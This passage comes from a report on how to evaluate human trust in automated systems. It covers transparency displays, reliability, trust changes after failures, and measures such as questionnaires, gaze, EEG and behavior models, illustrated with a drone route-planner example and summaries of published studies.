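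The evaluator should directly test whether the gap differs between the displays, because a significant gap with one and a nonsignificant gap with the other does not establish that difference. Here the gap grows by 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of reliability depends on the display.

A larger gap is evidence of better resolution in Lee and See's sense, but a score of 3.7 could still reflect too much or too little trust. A display that made every small error look alarming could also produce a large gap.

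No published comparison of interfaces appears to have used the STS, so there are no real scores to compare with these. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* gives evidence of equivalence between two tasks, not between two displays, and a display that shows the wind data could itself change how operators interpret the items.

### What the decisions must show

Even if trust ratings follow the planner's capability more closely, operators may not make better decisions. Suppose the group with the new display and the 65 percent reliable planner judged 100 routes, 65 sound and 35 bad. The table shows two ways the operators might have behaved, both compatible with an average STS score of 3.7. It assumes that operators who reject a route always find a sound one by hand.

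| | Old display | New display, selective operators | New display, wary operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound routes accepted, out of 65 | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| Bad routes rejected, out of 35 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 71 | 84 | 65 |
| Total cost, with error costs of 9 and 1 | 197 | 88 | 107 |

The selective operators use the new information to pick out bad routes. The wary operators reject just as many bad routes, but only because they have become suspicious of the planner in general, and they also reject 26 sound routes. An evaluator who looked only at the correct rejection rate, which is 74 percent for both, would see no difference between them.

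The wary operators do worse than those with the old display if both kinds of error are weighted equally, but better if accepting a bad route is weighted nine times as heavily as rejecting a sound one. With the nine-to-one weighting, however, rejecting all 100 routes would give a total weighted error of only 65 units, less than any result in the table. The planner is therefore too unreliable to use under that weighting, whatever its display.

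The evaluator should call the new display better only if operators reject more of the bad routes it was meant to reveal, reject at least as many bad routes of other kinds, and accept about as many sound routes as before at both levels of reliability. The total cost of errors should also fall, and operators should still decide within the twenty seconds they have. If operators' trust matches the system's capability more closely, that is supporting evidence, but it cannot make up for decisions that do not improve.

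### Better decisions without more trust

Gegoff and colleagues tested two displays at two levels of reliability, with a separate group for each combination. The 193 participants, whose average age was about 21, each completed 120 missions. In each mission, they had up to 60 seconds to accept or reject the vehicle that the program recommended, and then learned whether they and the program had been right. They could earn a bonus of up to 18 Australian dollars for good performance.

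Only the high-transparency display showed the hazards behind the program's scores. The program was 65 percent reliable for half the participants and 90 percent for the other half.

| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Time taken for correct decisions | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

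People with the high-transparency display made better use of correct advice, decided faster and found the work less demanding than those with the medium-transparency display. But they did not trust the program measurably more, and they were no more confident in their correct decisions. The gap in trust between the more and less reliable programs was also similar, at 1.07 standard deviations with medium transparency and 1.27 with high. An evaluator using only a trust questionnaire would have missed these benefits, even after comparing the gaps.

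Higher transparency improved hit rates mostly with the less reliable program. With medium transparency, the hit rate was about one standard deviation lower for the less reliable program than for the more reliable one. With high transparency, the difference was no longer significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the extra disuse that low reliability had caused.

Their strict definition of a hit complicates this conclusion, because participants also had to judge the program's information correctly. The less reliable program probably made more harmless mistakes, which left its recommendation right. A participant who accepted the recommended vehicle without noticing such a mistake did not score a hit. Some of the apparent disuse with the medium-transparency display may therefore have been a failure to spot harmless mistakes. Separate counts of accepted vehicles and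 detected mistakes would distinguish the two.

High transparency did not prevent misuse of the more reliable program. People with this display had the information to detect wrong recommendations, but they rejected only 65 percent of those from the more reliable program, compared with 76 percent from the less reliable one. With medium transparency, the figure for the more reliable program was similar, at 67 percent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the extra information when the program was usually right. However, the effect of reliability on correct rejections did not differ significantly between the displays, so the experiment does not establish that transparency made misuse more sensitive to reliability.

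The researchers told half of the participants that the program was "only reasonably reliable" and the other half that it was "highly reliable" but imperfect. Some of the difference in trust between the two programs may have come from these descriptions rather than from experience. An evaluator who wants to know whether a display helps operators discover a system's reliability should describe the system to everyone in the same words.

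### Information that persuades without helping

A more detailed display can raise trust even when the details do not help people detect errors. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes two experiments in which students used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, which they were to do if at least 6 inches fell. The forecasts led to the right decision 70 percent of the time for some students and 90 percent for others. Each student judged ten forecasts shown alone and ten shown with raw data: a map of the storm and icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure.

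In the first experiment, with 208 students, the raw data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so students could not use the data to detect errors. In the second, with 163 students, the data matched the actual snowfall, so a student who understood the icons could have spotted a bad forecast.

| Effect of adding raw data | Data always matched the forecast | Data matched the actual snowfall |
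|---|---|---|
| Trust on seeing each forecast | Rose | Rose |
| Trust at the end | No significant change | Rose with the 70% reliable forecasts |
| Following the forecast | No significant change | Fell |
| Share of right decisions | Fell | No significant change |

In the first experiment, the data shown with forecasts seemed to persuade students rather than help them. They trusted each forecast more when it came with data, by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, but their decisions got worse, by the equivalent of going from 70 percent right to about 62 percent. At the end, 55 percent said the forecasts with data had been more accurate, although the two sets were equally accurate.

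In the second experiment, showing students the data made their trust follow reliability less closely. After the ten forecasts, students trusted the 90 percent reliable forecasts 0.84 points more than the 70 percent reliable ones when they saw no data, but only about 0.42 points more when they did. The STS example showed the opposite pattern. Short suggests that students may have trusted the icons rather than the forecasts, which would explain why they reported more trust but followed the forecasts less often. Asking students separately about their trust in the forecasts and in the data could have tested this.

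Students may have gained little from the useful data because it was hard to interpret. Three icons in favor of heavy snow, for instance, stood for anything from 6 to 8 inches, and nobody told the students how to combine the icons. Even so, 78 and 84 percent of students in the two experiments preferred the forecasts that came with the data.

The test cases were also poorly matched. Among the 90 percent reliable forecasts in the first experiment, the only wrong forecast shown without data came second out of ten and predicted too much snow, while the only wrong one shown with data came fifth and predicted too little. These mismatches could partly explain any difference between the displays. One error per display is far too few to measure how well a person rejects wrong advice.

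### Results from other transparency experiments

Other experiments that varied both transparency and reliability have produced conflicting results. Gegoff and colleagues describe one with a simulated swarm of vehicles, in which transparency improved trust and decision accuracy about as much at 70 percent reliability as at 90 percent. In another, participants monitored a team of soldiers with advice that was right 67 or 100 percent of the time, and only reliability affected trust. Short cites a 2017 experiment by Kaltenbach and Dolgov on a coffee production task, in which showing several lines of text about the system instead of one increased the effect of reliability on trust. The STS example shows the same pattern, though with a different trust measure.

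Short also expected transparency to reduce the effect of reliability on trust and cites Gegoff and colleagues for this finding, but they found that transparency reduced the effect of reliability on hit rates, not on trust. Readers need to check whether a claim that transparency "interacts with reliability" refers to people's stated trust or to their decisions.

Pooled results are more favorable to transparency. According to Short, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency increased trust with an average effect size of 0.81, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The meta-analysis also separated routine operation from cases where the automation failed:

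| Average effect of transparency | Routine operation | Automation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, but by less than half as much when it failed, although it raised trust and dependence more. An evaluator who averaged over all cases could therefore report a large benefit from a display that helps only modestly with the rare failures it was designed for. Transparency also took many forms in these studies, including explanations, confidence ratings and raw data, so the average effect poorly predicts how any particular display will perform.

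### A voice that signaled uncertainty

Carter and colleagues used a periscope study to test their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), which defines trust as a person's confidence that they can predict when the automation will fail. According to the model, human-like features will improve people's decisions only if those features carry information that helps people predict errors. In this study, a tone of voice carried that information.

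The automated adviser told participants each ship's class and heading. The researchers gave it either a humanoid robot's face or a camera lens, and one of three voices. One voice was monotone, another rose and fell at random, and the third rose, as in a question, on any part of the advice that was wrong and fell on the parts that were right.

| Average result | Monotone voice | Random inflection | Meaningful inflection |
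|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (TOAST, from 1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| d′ | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice, from 1 to 7 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |

Meaningful inflection more than doubled d′, a measure of how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice, from 2.06 to 4.54. At 2.06, someone with no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 85 percent of correct advice and 15 percent of incorrect advice. At 4.54, they would accept about 99 percent of correct advice and 1 percent of incorrect advice.

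The trust questionnaire, TOAST, was much less sensitive. People trusted the adviser more with meaningful inflection than with the monotone, but there was negligible evidence that they trusted it more with meaningful inflection than with random inflection. An evaluator who compared the two inflected voices using only TOAST would have had little reason to prefer meaningful inflection, even though it almost eliminated errors.

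The robot face made no difference. Average trust was 4.93 with either the face or the lens, and average d′ was 3.06 with the face and 2.87 with the lens. This result is weaker than it looks, because participants did not rate the face as more human-like than the lens. In a follow-up survey, 17 people who saw both images did rate the face as more human-like, so the original participants may simply have had nothing to compare it with. A stronger test would need a face that participants recognize as more human-like during the experiment.

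The voice probably had a larger effect than any real interface could achieve. The adviser sounded uncertain every time it was wrong and never when it was right, so participants could have detected every error from the voice alone. Real systems cannot detect their own errors perfectly. If a route planner flagged 70 percent of its bad routes and 20 percent of its sound ones, operators would still have to decide how much to rely on the flag. The experiment also used only one overall level of reliability, 50 percent, so it cannot show whether the voice helps people adjust their trust to more and less reliable systems.

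### Displaying a model's uncertainty and limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about a system's limits in advance would make their trust better match its accuracy. Everyone in their study of skin images used the same display, which showed a cancer score, a reliability score for the case and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the result. The groups differed only in their introduction to the system. One group saw no examples of its results. Three others saw confident results, unconfident results or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the result.

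Compared with seeing no examples, the explanation of limits changed people's trust ratings for individual results only slightly and inconsistently. It had no clear effect on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole after adjusting for people's general tendency to trust AI and other background differences. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident did not matter either.

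On average, the set of images people saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how far their case ratings were from the system's measured performance. Their introduction to the system explained about another 3 percent. An evaluator who gave each display a different set of cases could easily mistake the effect of the cases for an effect of the display.

Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy for each case correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so asking for all three added little. Because participants never had to act on the results, the study cannot show whether knowing about the limits would have led them to reject more wrong ones.

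Studies that compare interfaces also need a carefully chosen comparison group. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which 96 people received only accuracy percentages for programs that recognize handwritten digits, while another 100 also received a picture of which images were uncertain. The second group compared two equally accurate programs, one that marked badly written digits as uncertain and one that marked clearly written ones. Someone who understood the display should trust the first program more, so the design can test whether people use the uncertainty information or are merely impressed by it.

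But the two programs also differed in how many images the display marked as uncertain, so a preference for one could mean that people had examined the digits, or only that they liked seeing less uncertainty. Newen and colleagues could have separated these explanations by marking the same number of images as uncertain for both programs. For the drone, an evaluator could do the same by comparing a display that flags the planner's riskiest routes with one that flags the same number of routes at random.

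### Usability, reading load and training

Trust ratings may depend on how pleasant an interface is to use. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a framework for describing how trustworthy AI systems are, treats usability and trustworthiness as separate influences on a person's experience of a system, which in turn affects trust. In Gegoff and colleagues' study, people's trust in the program correlated strongly with how usable they rated it. A smoother map or a clearer font might therefore raise operators' trust in a route planner without giving them any information about its routes.

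Measuring usability helps, but adjusting for it statistically can be misleading. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study scored the more reliable program 68.7 for usability and the less reliable one 56.3, a larger difference than between the displays. They apparently found the program harder to use when it made more mistakes. If useful information makes a planner easier to use and also improves trust, adjusting for usability would remove part of the benefit the evaluator is trying to measure.

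A better approach is to add a third display that is as attractive and detailed as the new one but contains no useful information. For the drone, it could show the battery's temperature in the same large type that the new display uses for the age of the wind reading. Carter and colleagues' randomly inflected voice served this purpose because it sounded about as human as the meaningfully inflected one. If both displays raise trust equally, operators are responding to something other than the wind information.

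Extra information also takes time to read, although participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study decided faster when they had more of it. The researchers attribute this to their use of icons and graphs, where other studies had mostly used text. But participants had a minute for each decision and nothing else to do. A drone operator with twenty seconds and a radio to answer might not read the extra information, or might read it and miss a call. The evaluator should therefore test each display under the real time limit and alongside the operator's other duties, and measure performance on those duties too. If a display fails under these conditions, testing it again without time pressure can show whether the information was useless or operators had no time to use it.

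Unequal training can cause differences between groups that are unrelated to the display. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, only the group with meaningful inflection learned that the adviser could express certainty and uncertainty, and practiced until they could tell the two tones apart. They needed this practice to understand the voice, but it also drew their attention to the adviser's mistakes, so the result reflects the combined effect of the voice and the training. Gegoff and colleagues kept training length equal by giving every group a 20-minute video about its own display.

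Training sessions of equal length can still differ in content. If training on the new drone display explains that outdated wind readings lead to bad routes, operators with the old display should receive the same explanation. Otherwise they may do worse because they do not know about the fault, and the evaluator would credit the new display with a benefit that a short briefing could provide. Before the test, the evaluator should also check that all operators can read their own display.

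### When operators do not notice the difference in reliability

An experiment that varies both display and reliability works only if operators experience the more and less reliable systems differently. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues tried to create this difference for 22 US Army drone operators, who averaged about six years' experience. Each operator flew a 60-minute simulated mission with a system that reported armored vehicles. Ten percent of the reports were false for half of the operators, and 30 percent were false for the other half.

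The researchers expected trust to differ by about one standard deviation. The measured difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations and was not significant on either the Jian scale or another trust questionnaire. With 11 people per group, even a difference of one standard deviation would have reached significance only about 60 percent of the time, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

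The operators may have had little attention to spare for the system's mistakes. Their main task was searching for a person in a crowded area, and checking the reports came second. They also flew in the evening after a duty day of more than 12 hours. When Wilson and colleagues took fatigue into account, they found that operators, especially the most tired, trusted the more accurate system more. But that analysis divided 22 people into six groups, so it is better treated as an idea for another study than as a finding.

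The difference in accuracy affected some specific beliefs without changing the total scores. Operators with the more accurate system agreed more strongly that it "analyzes problems consistently", by 0.91 points, and that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain, by 1.36 points. These were two items out of many, though, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes a difference in the expected direction easier to find.

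An evaluator can check for this problem in a pilot test by asking operators how often the system was wrong. In the first experiment, Short's students with the 70 percent reliable forecasts estimated that 32 percent had been wrong, close to the true 30 percent. Those with the 90 percent reliable forecasts estimated 16 percent, when the true figure was 10 percent. Despite this overestimate, the students clearly noticed a difference in reliability.

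If operators' estimates of the two planners' error rates barely differ in the pilot, the evaluator can include more cases, give clearer feedback or widen the difference in reliability between the planners. It is best to do this with the old display, because the new display may be meant to help operators notice errors. If operators with the old display think both planners are wrong about 20 percent of the time, while those with the new display estimate 12 and 33 percent, the new display has shown them a difference that the old one did not.

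## Tracking trust while the system is in use

Trust tends to build with experience, drop after a failure and then recover at least partly. Many evaluations ask operators to rate their trust only once, at the end of a session, so the rating depends heavily on what happened just before it.

### One final score, two histories

Suppose two operators each complete six flights with the route planner and fill in the three-item S-TIAS after every flight.

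| Flight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A's trust | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Operator B's trust | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Both operators finish with a trust score of 5.0. Operator A has never seen the planner fail, and their trust is still rising. Operator B trusted the planner almost completely until it sent the drone toward a power line on the fourth flight. Operator A may need to practice handling a failure, while the evaluator should check whether operator B has started to reject sound routes. If the near miss had come on the last flight, operator B would have finished at about 3.3, and an evaluator who saw only that score might have concluded that B had never trusted the planner much.

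Trust can change in very different ways while people use a system. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026), ten people supervised simulated surveillance satellites and rated their trust from 0 to 1 every 30 seconds. During one trial of about 11 minutes, one person's trust swung back and forth over a range of 0.76. In other trials, one person's trust drifted within a range of 0.32 and another's stayed within 0.15. An average of these three curves would describe none of them, so evaluators should plot each operator's ratings before averaging them.

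### Trust before and after a failure

Researchers at Ulm University tracked drivers' trust in two driving simulator experiments published in 2019. In the first, 31 people supervised an automated car on a highway while playing Tetris on a tablet. The simulation paused after each of seven overtaking maneuvers so they could rate their trust on a shortened Jian scale. Everyone received two take-over requests, in which the car prompts the driver to take control because it has reached a known limit. For 16 of the drivers, the car also malfunctioned before the fourth rating. It signaled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

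| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | No malfunction | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main drive | 4.88 | 5.04 |
| Before the first take-over request | 5.51 | 5.53 |
| Just after it | 5.21 | 5.35 |
| Third overtaking maneuver | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| Fourth maneuver, or malfunction | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| Fifth maneuver | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| Seventh maneuver | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| Just after the second take-over request | 5.12 | 5.80 |
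| Final rating | 5.02 | 5.50 |

After the malfunction, trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after one more maneuver. By the seventh maneuver, the two groups did not differ measurably, although with a sample of 31, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Among drivers who experienced no malfunction, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72, then dropped after the second take-over request and finished at 5.02. A researcher with only the first and last ratings would have concluded that the drive had hardly changed their trust. Trust may have recovered later, but the experiment ended after one more rating.

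The questionnaire may have caused part of the drop in trust at the fourth maneuver. At that point, the researchers used seven trust items instead of five and added questions about the car's competence, reliability and predictability. They suspect the extra questions made drivers more critical. Trust also fell by 0.11 points in the group without a malfunction, so a fairer estimate of the malfunction's effect is 0.63 − 0.11 = 0.52 points. Evaluators can avoid effects from changes in the questionnaire by asking the same questions every time.

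The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether information given in advance would reduce the drop in trust. Half the drivers learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. They also experienced a malfunction and a safe stop during practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode. When the car malfunctioned on the main drive, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among 11 uninformed drivers, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among 12 informed ones. Learning about the fault had not measurably lowered trust before the drive.

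Trust fell significantly only in the uninformed group, but the researchers did not test whether the change in trust differed between the two groups. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. A smaller drop is desirable only if the information made drivers' earlier trust more accurate. Ideally, informed drivers would trust the car less near white trucks and as much as before elsewhere, but a rating of the whole car cannot show whether they did.

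These malfunctions ended in a safe stop, and trust may not recover as easily from worse ones. *Remotely seeing is believing* (Jin, Xiao and Hyde, 2026) cites a study by Fu and colleagues in which people used a physical dial to report their trust in a simulated automated vehicle. In that study, poor driving could damage trust permanently.

### Trust formed by watching

Operators may form an opinion of a system before they use it, for example from videos. Jin and colleagues studied trust in cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under computer control, such as automated vehicles and power plants. They showed 83 people a 30-minute video of automated vehicles driving either well or badly. A week later, 75 of them returned to watch a video of a power plant or a robotic assembly line working well. Participants completed an 18-item questionnaire before and after each video. Every five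 minutes while watching, they also clicked a button for the emotion they felt most strongly.

Trust in automated vehicles rose among viewers who saw good driving and fell among those who saw bad driving, and both changes were large. But viewers could see each other's emotions and comments, so some of the change may have spread from person to person. They also faced no risk if the vehicle failed, unlike someone riding in it.

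Jin and colleagues expected people who had seen bad driving to also trust the second system less. At the start of the second session, however, trust did not differ measurably between the groups. Among those who then watched the assembly line, people who had seen bad driving finished with higher trust than those who had seen good driving. The researchers suggest a contrast effect, in which a bad first experience lowers expectations and makes the next system look better. The power plant video produced no such difference, so the effect needs another test. If it is real, an evaluator who shows operators a poor planner before a good one could overestimate their trust in the good one.

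### A simple model of how trust changes

A short equation can describe how trust might change after each event:

T(next) = T + a(outcome − T)

T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *a* sets how far one event moves trust. If T is 0.6 and *a* is 0.2, a success raises trust to 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68, and a failure lowers it to 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48.

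Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee that has the same form but uses the operator's belief about the automation's capability instead of the outcome, and adds a random term for other influences. An earlier model by Lee and Moray predicts trust from the previous level of trust and from the system's performance and faults on the current and previous trials. Lee and Moray tested it on people who ran a simulated orange juice plant and rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days.

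Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* that researchers often find that failures change trust more than successes do. The equation partly explains this even with a single value of *a*, because high trust can fall further than it can rise. At a trust level of 0.8, for example, a success adds 0.04 and a failure subtracts 0.16, but at 0.5 the two changes are equal. If failures still have a larger effect at that level, the model needs a separate, larger *a* for them.

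The table compares a single *a* of 0.2 with separate values of 0.1 for successes and 0.4 for failures.

| | Single *a* | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before a failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trust just after it | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Trust after three more successes | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.80 | 3 | 10 |
| Long-run average with a planner that is right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.50 |

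The last row follows from finding the level at which expected gains and losses cancel out. If *p* is the planner's reliability, and a<sub>S</sub> and a<sub>F</sub> are the values for successes and failures, that level is

p × a<sub>S</sub> / [p × a<sub>S</sub> + (1 − p) × a<sub>F</sub>]

Average trust settles at the planner's reliability if *a* is the same for successes and failures, but below it if *a* is larger for failures. In the second case, operators could distrust a good planner even after hundreds of flights.

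Even the version with two values does not fit the Ulm results very well. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the group averages give an *a* of about 0.13 for the malfunction, about 0.35 for the next successful maneuver, and only about 0.10 for each of the two after that. One explanation is that drivers quickly decided the malfunction did not matter much because the car had stopped safely. The equation treats all failures alike, whereas Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that operators lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task than at a hard one.

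The equation also gives the thousandth flight as much influence as the first, although trust tends to stabilize. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a model that keeps running totals of favorable evidence, α, and unfavorable evidence, β, and estimates trust as α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to β. If α is 6, β is 4 and a failure adds 2 to β, trust falls from 0.60 to 6/12, or 0.50. For an operator with ten times as much experience (α = 60, β = 40), the same failure lowers trust only to 60/102, or about 0.59.

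### Ways to follow trust during a task

Evaluators can ask operators for repeated ratings, or estimate trust from other signals.

| Method | What it records | How it becomes a trust estimate | What else could change the signal | Disturbance to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short scale or single item | Answers at set points | Average of the answers | Mood, or a wish to seem consistent | A pause each time |
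| Slider or dial | The position the operator chooses | The position is the estimate | Forgetting to move it | Takes a hand and some attention |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest and how they move | Less checking counts as more trust, or a model learns the link from ratings | Workload, practice, boredom, screen layout | Little after setup |
| Skin conductance | Changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, caused by sweating | A model learns the link from ratings | Stress, heat, movement | Sensors on the skin, often the hand |
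| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | A model learns the link from ratings | Effort, fatigue, eye and muscle movements | A cap of electrodes and a long setup |
| Behavior model | Acceptances and overrides, often with the system's successes and failures | An equation or statistical model estimates trust after each event | Time pressure, rules, lack of alternatives | None |

Walker and colleagues advise planning repeated trust ratings around the points at which trust might change. The evaluator should also collect ratings after some uneventful periods. If the questionnaire appears only after failures, operators will learn that it means something went wrong, even when they had not noticed the failure. A single question is quick, but Walker and colleagues recommend using one only when there is no alternative, and confirming the result in later studies.

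Asking operators repeatedly about their trust can change their answers. Jin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which completing a questionnaire beforehand shifted later measures of attitudes by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. An evaluator can check for this effect by having a separate group of operators do the same task and rate their trust only at the end.

A slider gives a finer record of trust than a questionnaire, but it may disturb the operator just as much. Qin and colleagues' slider appeared on its own screen every 30 seconds, so each person gave more than 300 ratings over four days. To keep the ratings consistent in meaning, the researchers gave everyone the same definition of trust and told them to consider only this system and this task. A dial beside the controls would not interrupt the operator, but if it stays still for five minutes, the evaluator cannot tell whether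 trust was steady or the operator was too busy to turn it.

### Gaze

Operators who trust a system may check it less often. Sato, Inman and colleagues tested this by combining three experiments in their 2023 conference paper, *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. People who rated the automation's performance more highly looked less often at the monitoring task it was handling. Ratings of its process (its methods) and purpose (its designers' intentions) had no such relationship with gaze. Gaze may therefore reveal something about whether operators expect good results, but it is a poor guide to these other aspects of trust.

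A later experiment shows why changes in gaze over time are hard to interpret. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task and a monitoring task at once over three sessions, helped by a warning system that was 70 percent reliable. Over time, people's trust in the system's performance rose and they looked at the monitoring task less. They may have looked less because they trusted the system more, because practice had taught them to take in the display at a glance, or because they were bored. The researchers suggest that experience helped people calibrate their trust, but a rise in trust alone does not establish this.

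Both studies link gaze to questionnaire ratings of trust, but neither shows that an evaluator could use gaze to estimate how much a particular operator trusts a new system.

Wang and colleagues trained a program to detect over-trust and under-trust from eye movements. They analyzed data from ten people, who watched a simulated map of aircraft and other targets and accepted or rejected the system's alerts. The system's planned reliability was 50, 70, 80 or 90 percent, and participants knew the figure for each session. Each person judged 30 cases at each level and completed a trust questionnaire after every six. The researchers used their α and β model to estimate trust between questionnaires.

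They then converted trust to a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with the system's percentage of correct results. They labeled trust more than 5 percent above that figure as over-trust, and trust more than 5 percent below it as under-trust. The program learned to predict these labels from features such as the duration of saccades (quick eye movements between points) and fixations (the pauses between them).

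| | Under-trust | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the program's detections that were right | 80% | 84% |
| Recall: share of actual cases that the program detected | 88% | 51% |

The program missed about half the cases of over-trust, which is usually more dangerous than under-trust. It also depends on treating a trust score of 70 as equivalent to 70 percent reliability, but questionnaire scores don't necessarily correspond to reliability in this way.

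The labels also depend on the system's reliability, so a person whose trust stayed at 70 throughout would be labeled as over-trusting the 50 percent reliable system and under-trusting the 90 percent reliable one. A program could therefore score well by identifying the session from people's eye movements, without detecting any difference in trust. The researchers trained the program on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, but they report no test on people or tasks absent from the training data.

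They built a second program to estimate trust for the data that the first had classified as calibrated. It explained 90 percent of the variation in trust scores, but one of its inputs was the system's reliability. Where the calibrated label was correct, that input alone would give the trust score to within about 5 percent.

### Skin conductance and EEG

Skin conductance rises when people sweat, so it responds to many kinds of arousal. An operator may sweat because they distrust a route, because the cargo is urgent, or because the room is hot. Walker and colleagues mention a driving study that recorded both skin conductance and gaze. Combining the two can narrow down the explanations. If skin conductance rises while the operator repeatedly checks the planner, distrust is more plausible than if it rises during a difficult radio call.

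Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Qin and colleagues used 62 electrodes and measured signal strength in six frequency bands at each one, which gave 372 numbers for every trust rating. The ten participants worked with a different version of the satellite system on each of four days. The versions differed in how often they were right and how natural their explanations were.

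The researchers trained a separate model for each person. Their main model, called a state-space model, compresses the 372 numbers into two hidden values, tracks how those values change over time, and converts them into a trust estimate. They compared it with a simpler model that assumes linear relationships and with one that ignores time.

| | Main model | Linear model over time | Model without time |
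|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with slider ratings | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.170 |

The main model's correlation was significantly higher than those of the other two, but its error was not significantly lower than the linear model's. A correlation of 0.60 means the estimates accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in ratings. On a seven-point scale, an error of 0.123 would be about 0.7 points, which is larger than the drop in trust after the malfunction in the Ulm simulator.

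Even this accuracy may be hard to achieve in live use. The researchers tested each model on trials excluded from its training data, but both sets of trials came from the same person, task and four days. EEG signals can vary from day to day, for example because the cap sits differently. Since each person used only one version of the system per day, a model might identify the day from the signals and estimate that day's usual level of trust. The reported estimates also used EEG data from later in the trial, which would not be available during a live flight. Qin and colleagues point out that their model could run on past data alone, but the correlation of 0.60 does not apply to that version.

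Both the eye-tracking program and the EEG model learned to reproduce people's own ratings. They could be useful if they interrupted operators less, but close agreement with a slider does not show that they measure trust better than the slider does. An evaluator could test whether a physiological measure adds anything by checking whether it predicts operators' next decisions better than their latest rating alone. The test should include new operators and at least one new task.

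### Inferring trust from behavior

A model can also estimate trust without sensors or extra questions. Wang and colleagues describe one by Xu and Dudek that treats trust as a hidden quantity and estimates it from how well the automation performs and how the operator and the system behave. Such a model might lower its estimate when a drone operator overrides two routes in a row. But the link between trust and reliance is weak, so the overrides may have another cause, such as an instruction to avoid a village.

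A good fit to past ratings is not enough to validate such a model. Wang and colleagues' α and β model matched people's questionnaire scores with a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a close fit was easy because the model has four adjustable values and each person gave only five ratings at each level of reliability. A better test would set the values from an operator's first few flights and predict the ratings for later ones. The evaluator should also compare the model's predictions with the guess that the next rating will equal the last.

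### Recording system events and human responses together

A record of trust is much easier to interpret alongside a record of what the system was doing. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot testbed that logs both and is meant to correct misplaced trust during use. They ran it in hiring, financial and legal scenarios and recorded 144 steps over 15 sessions.

CRiDiT calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, M and H. M estimates the system's trustworthiness from events that a human observer marks as evidence for or against the system and rates for severity. H estimates the user's trust from the user's own ratings and whether they accept the chatbot's answers. If H exceeds M by more than a set threshold, the program classifies the user as over-trusting, displays a warning and prompts the chatbot to respond, for example by explaining itself. With an H of 0.80, an M of 0.55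 and a threshold of 0.15, the gap of 0.25 would trigger the warning and the prompt.

Running the system revealed faults in the design. M started from a general benchmark score rather than evidence about the task. Lowering the thresholds for riskier situations did not change how the program responded to risk as intended. The program was also designed to answer over-trust with explanations, but in the logs, corrections narrowed the gap between M and the user's trust in all six observed cases. This is weak evidence that corrections improved users' judgment, because a correction could narrow the gap by raising M even if the user's trust stayed the same.

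Both H and M also have limits. Acceptance and rejection make up about 85 percent of the weight in H, so someone who accepts an answer for lack of time looks like someone who trusts it. M depends on an observer's opinion of events rather than a direct measurement of the answers' quality. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should base its decisions on the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two summary numbers.

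A drone evaluator can keep that evidence in a shared log. In this invented example, the operator rates their trust from 1 to 7 after each event.

| Time | System event | Operator's response | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
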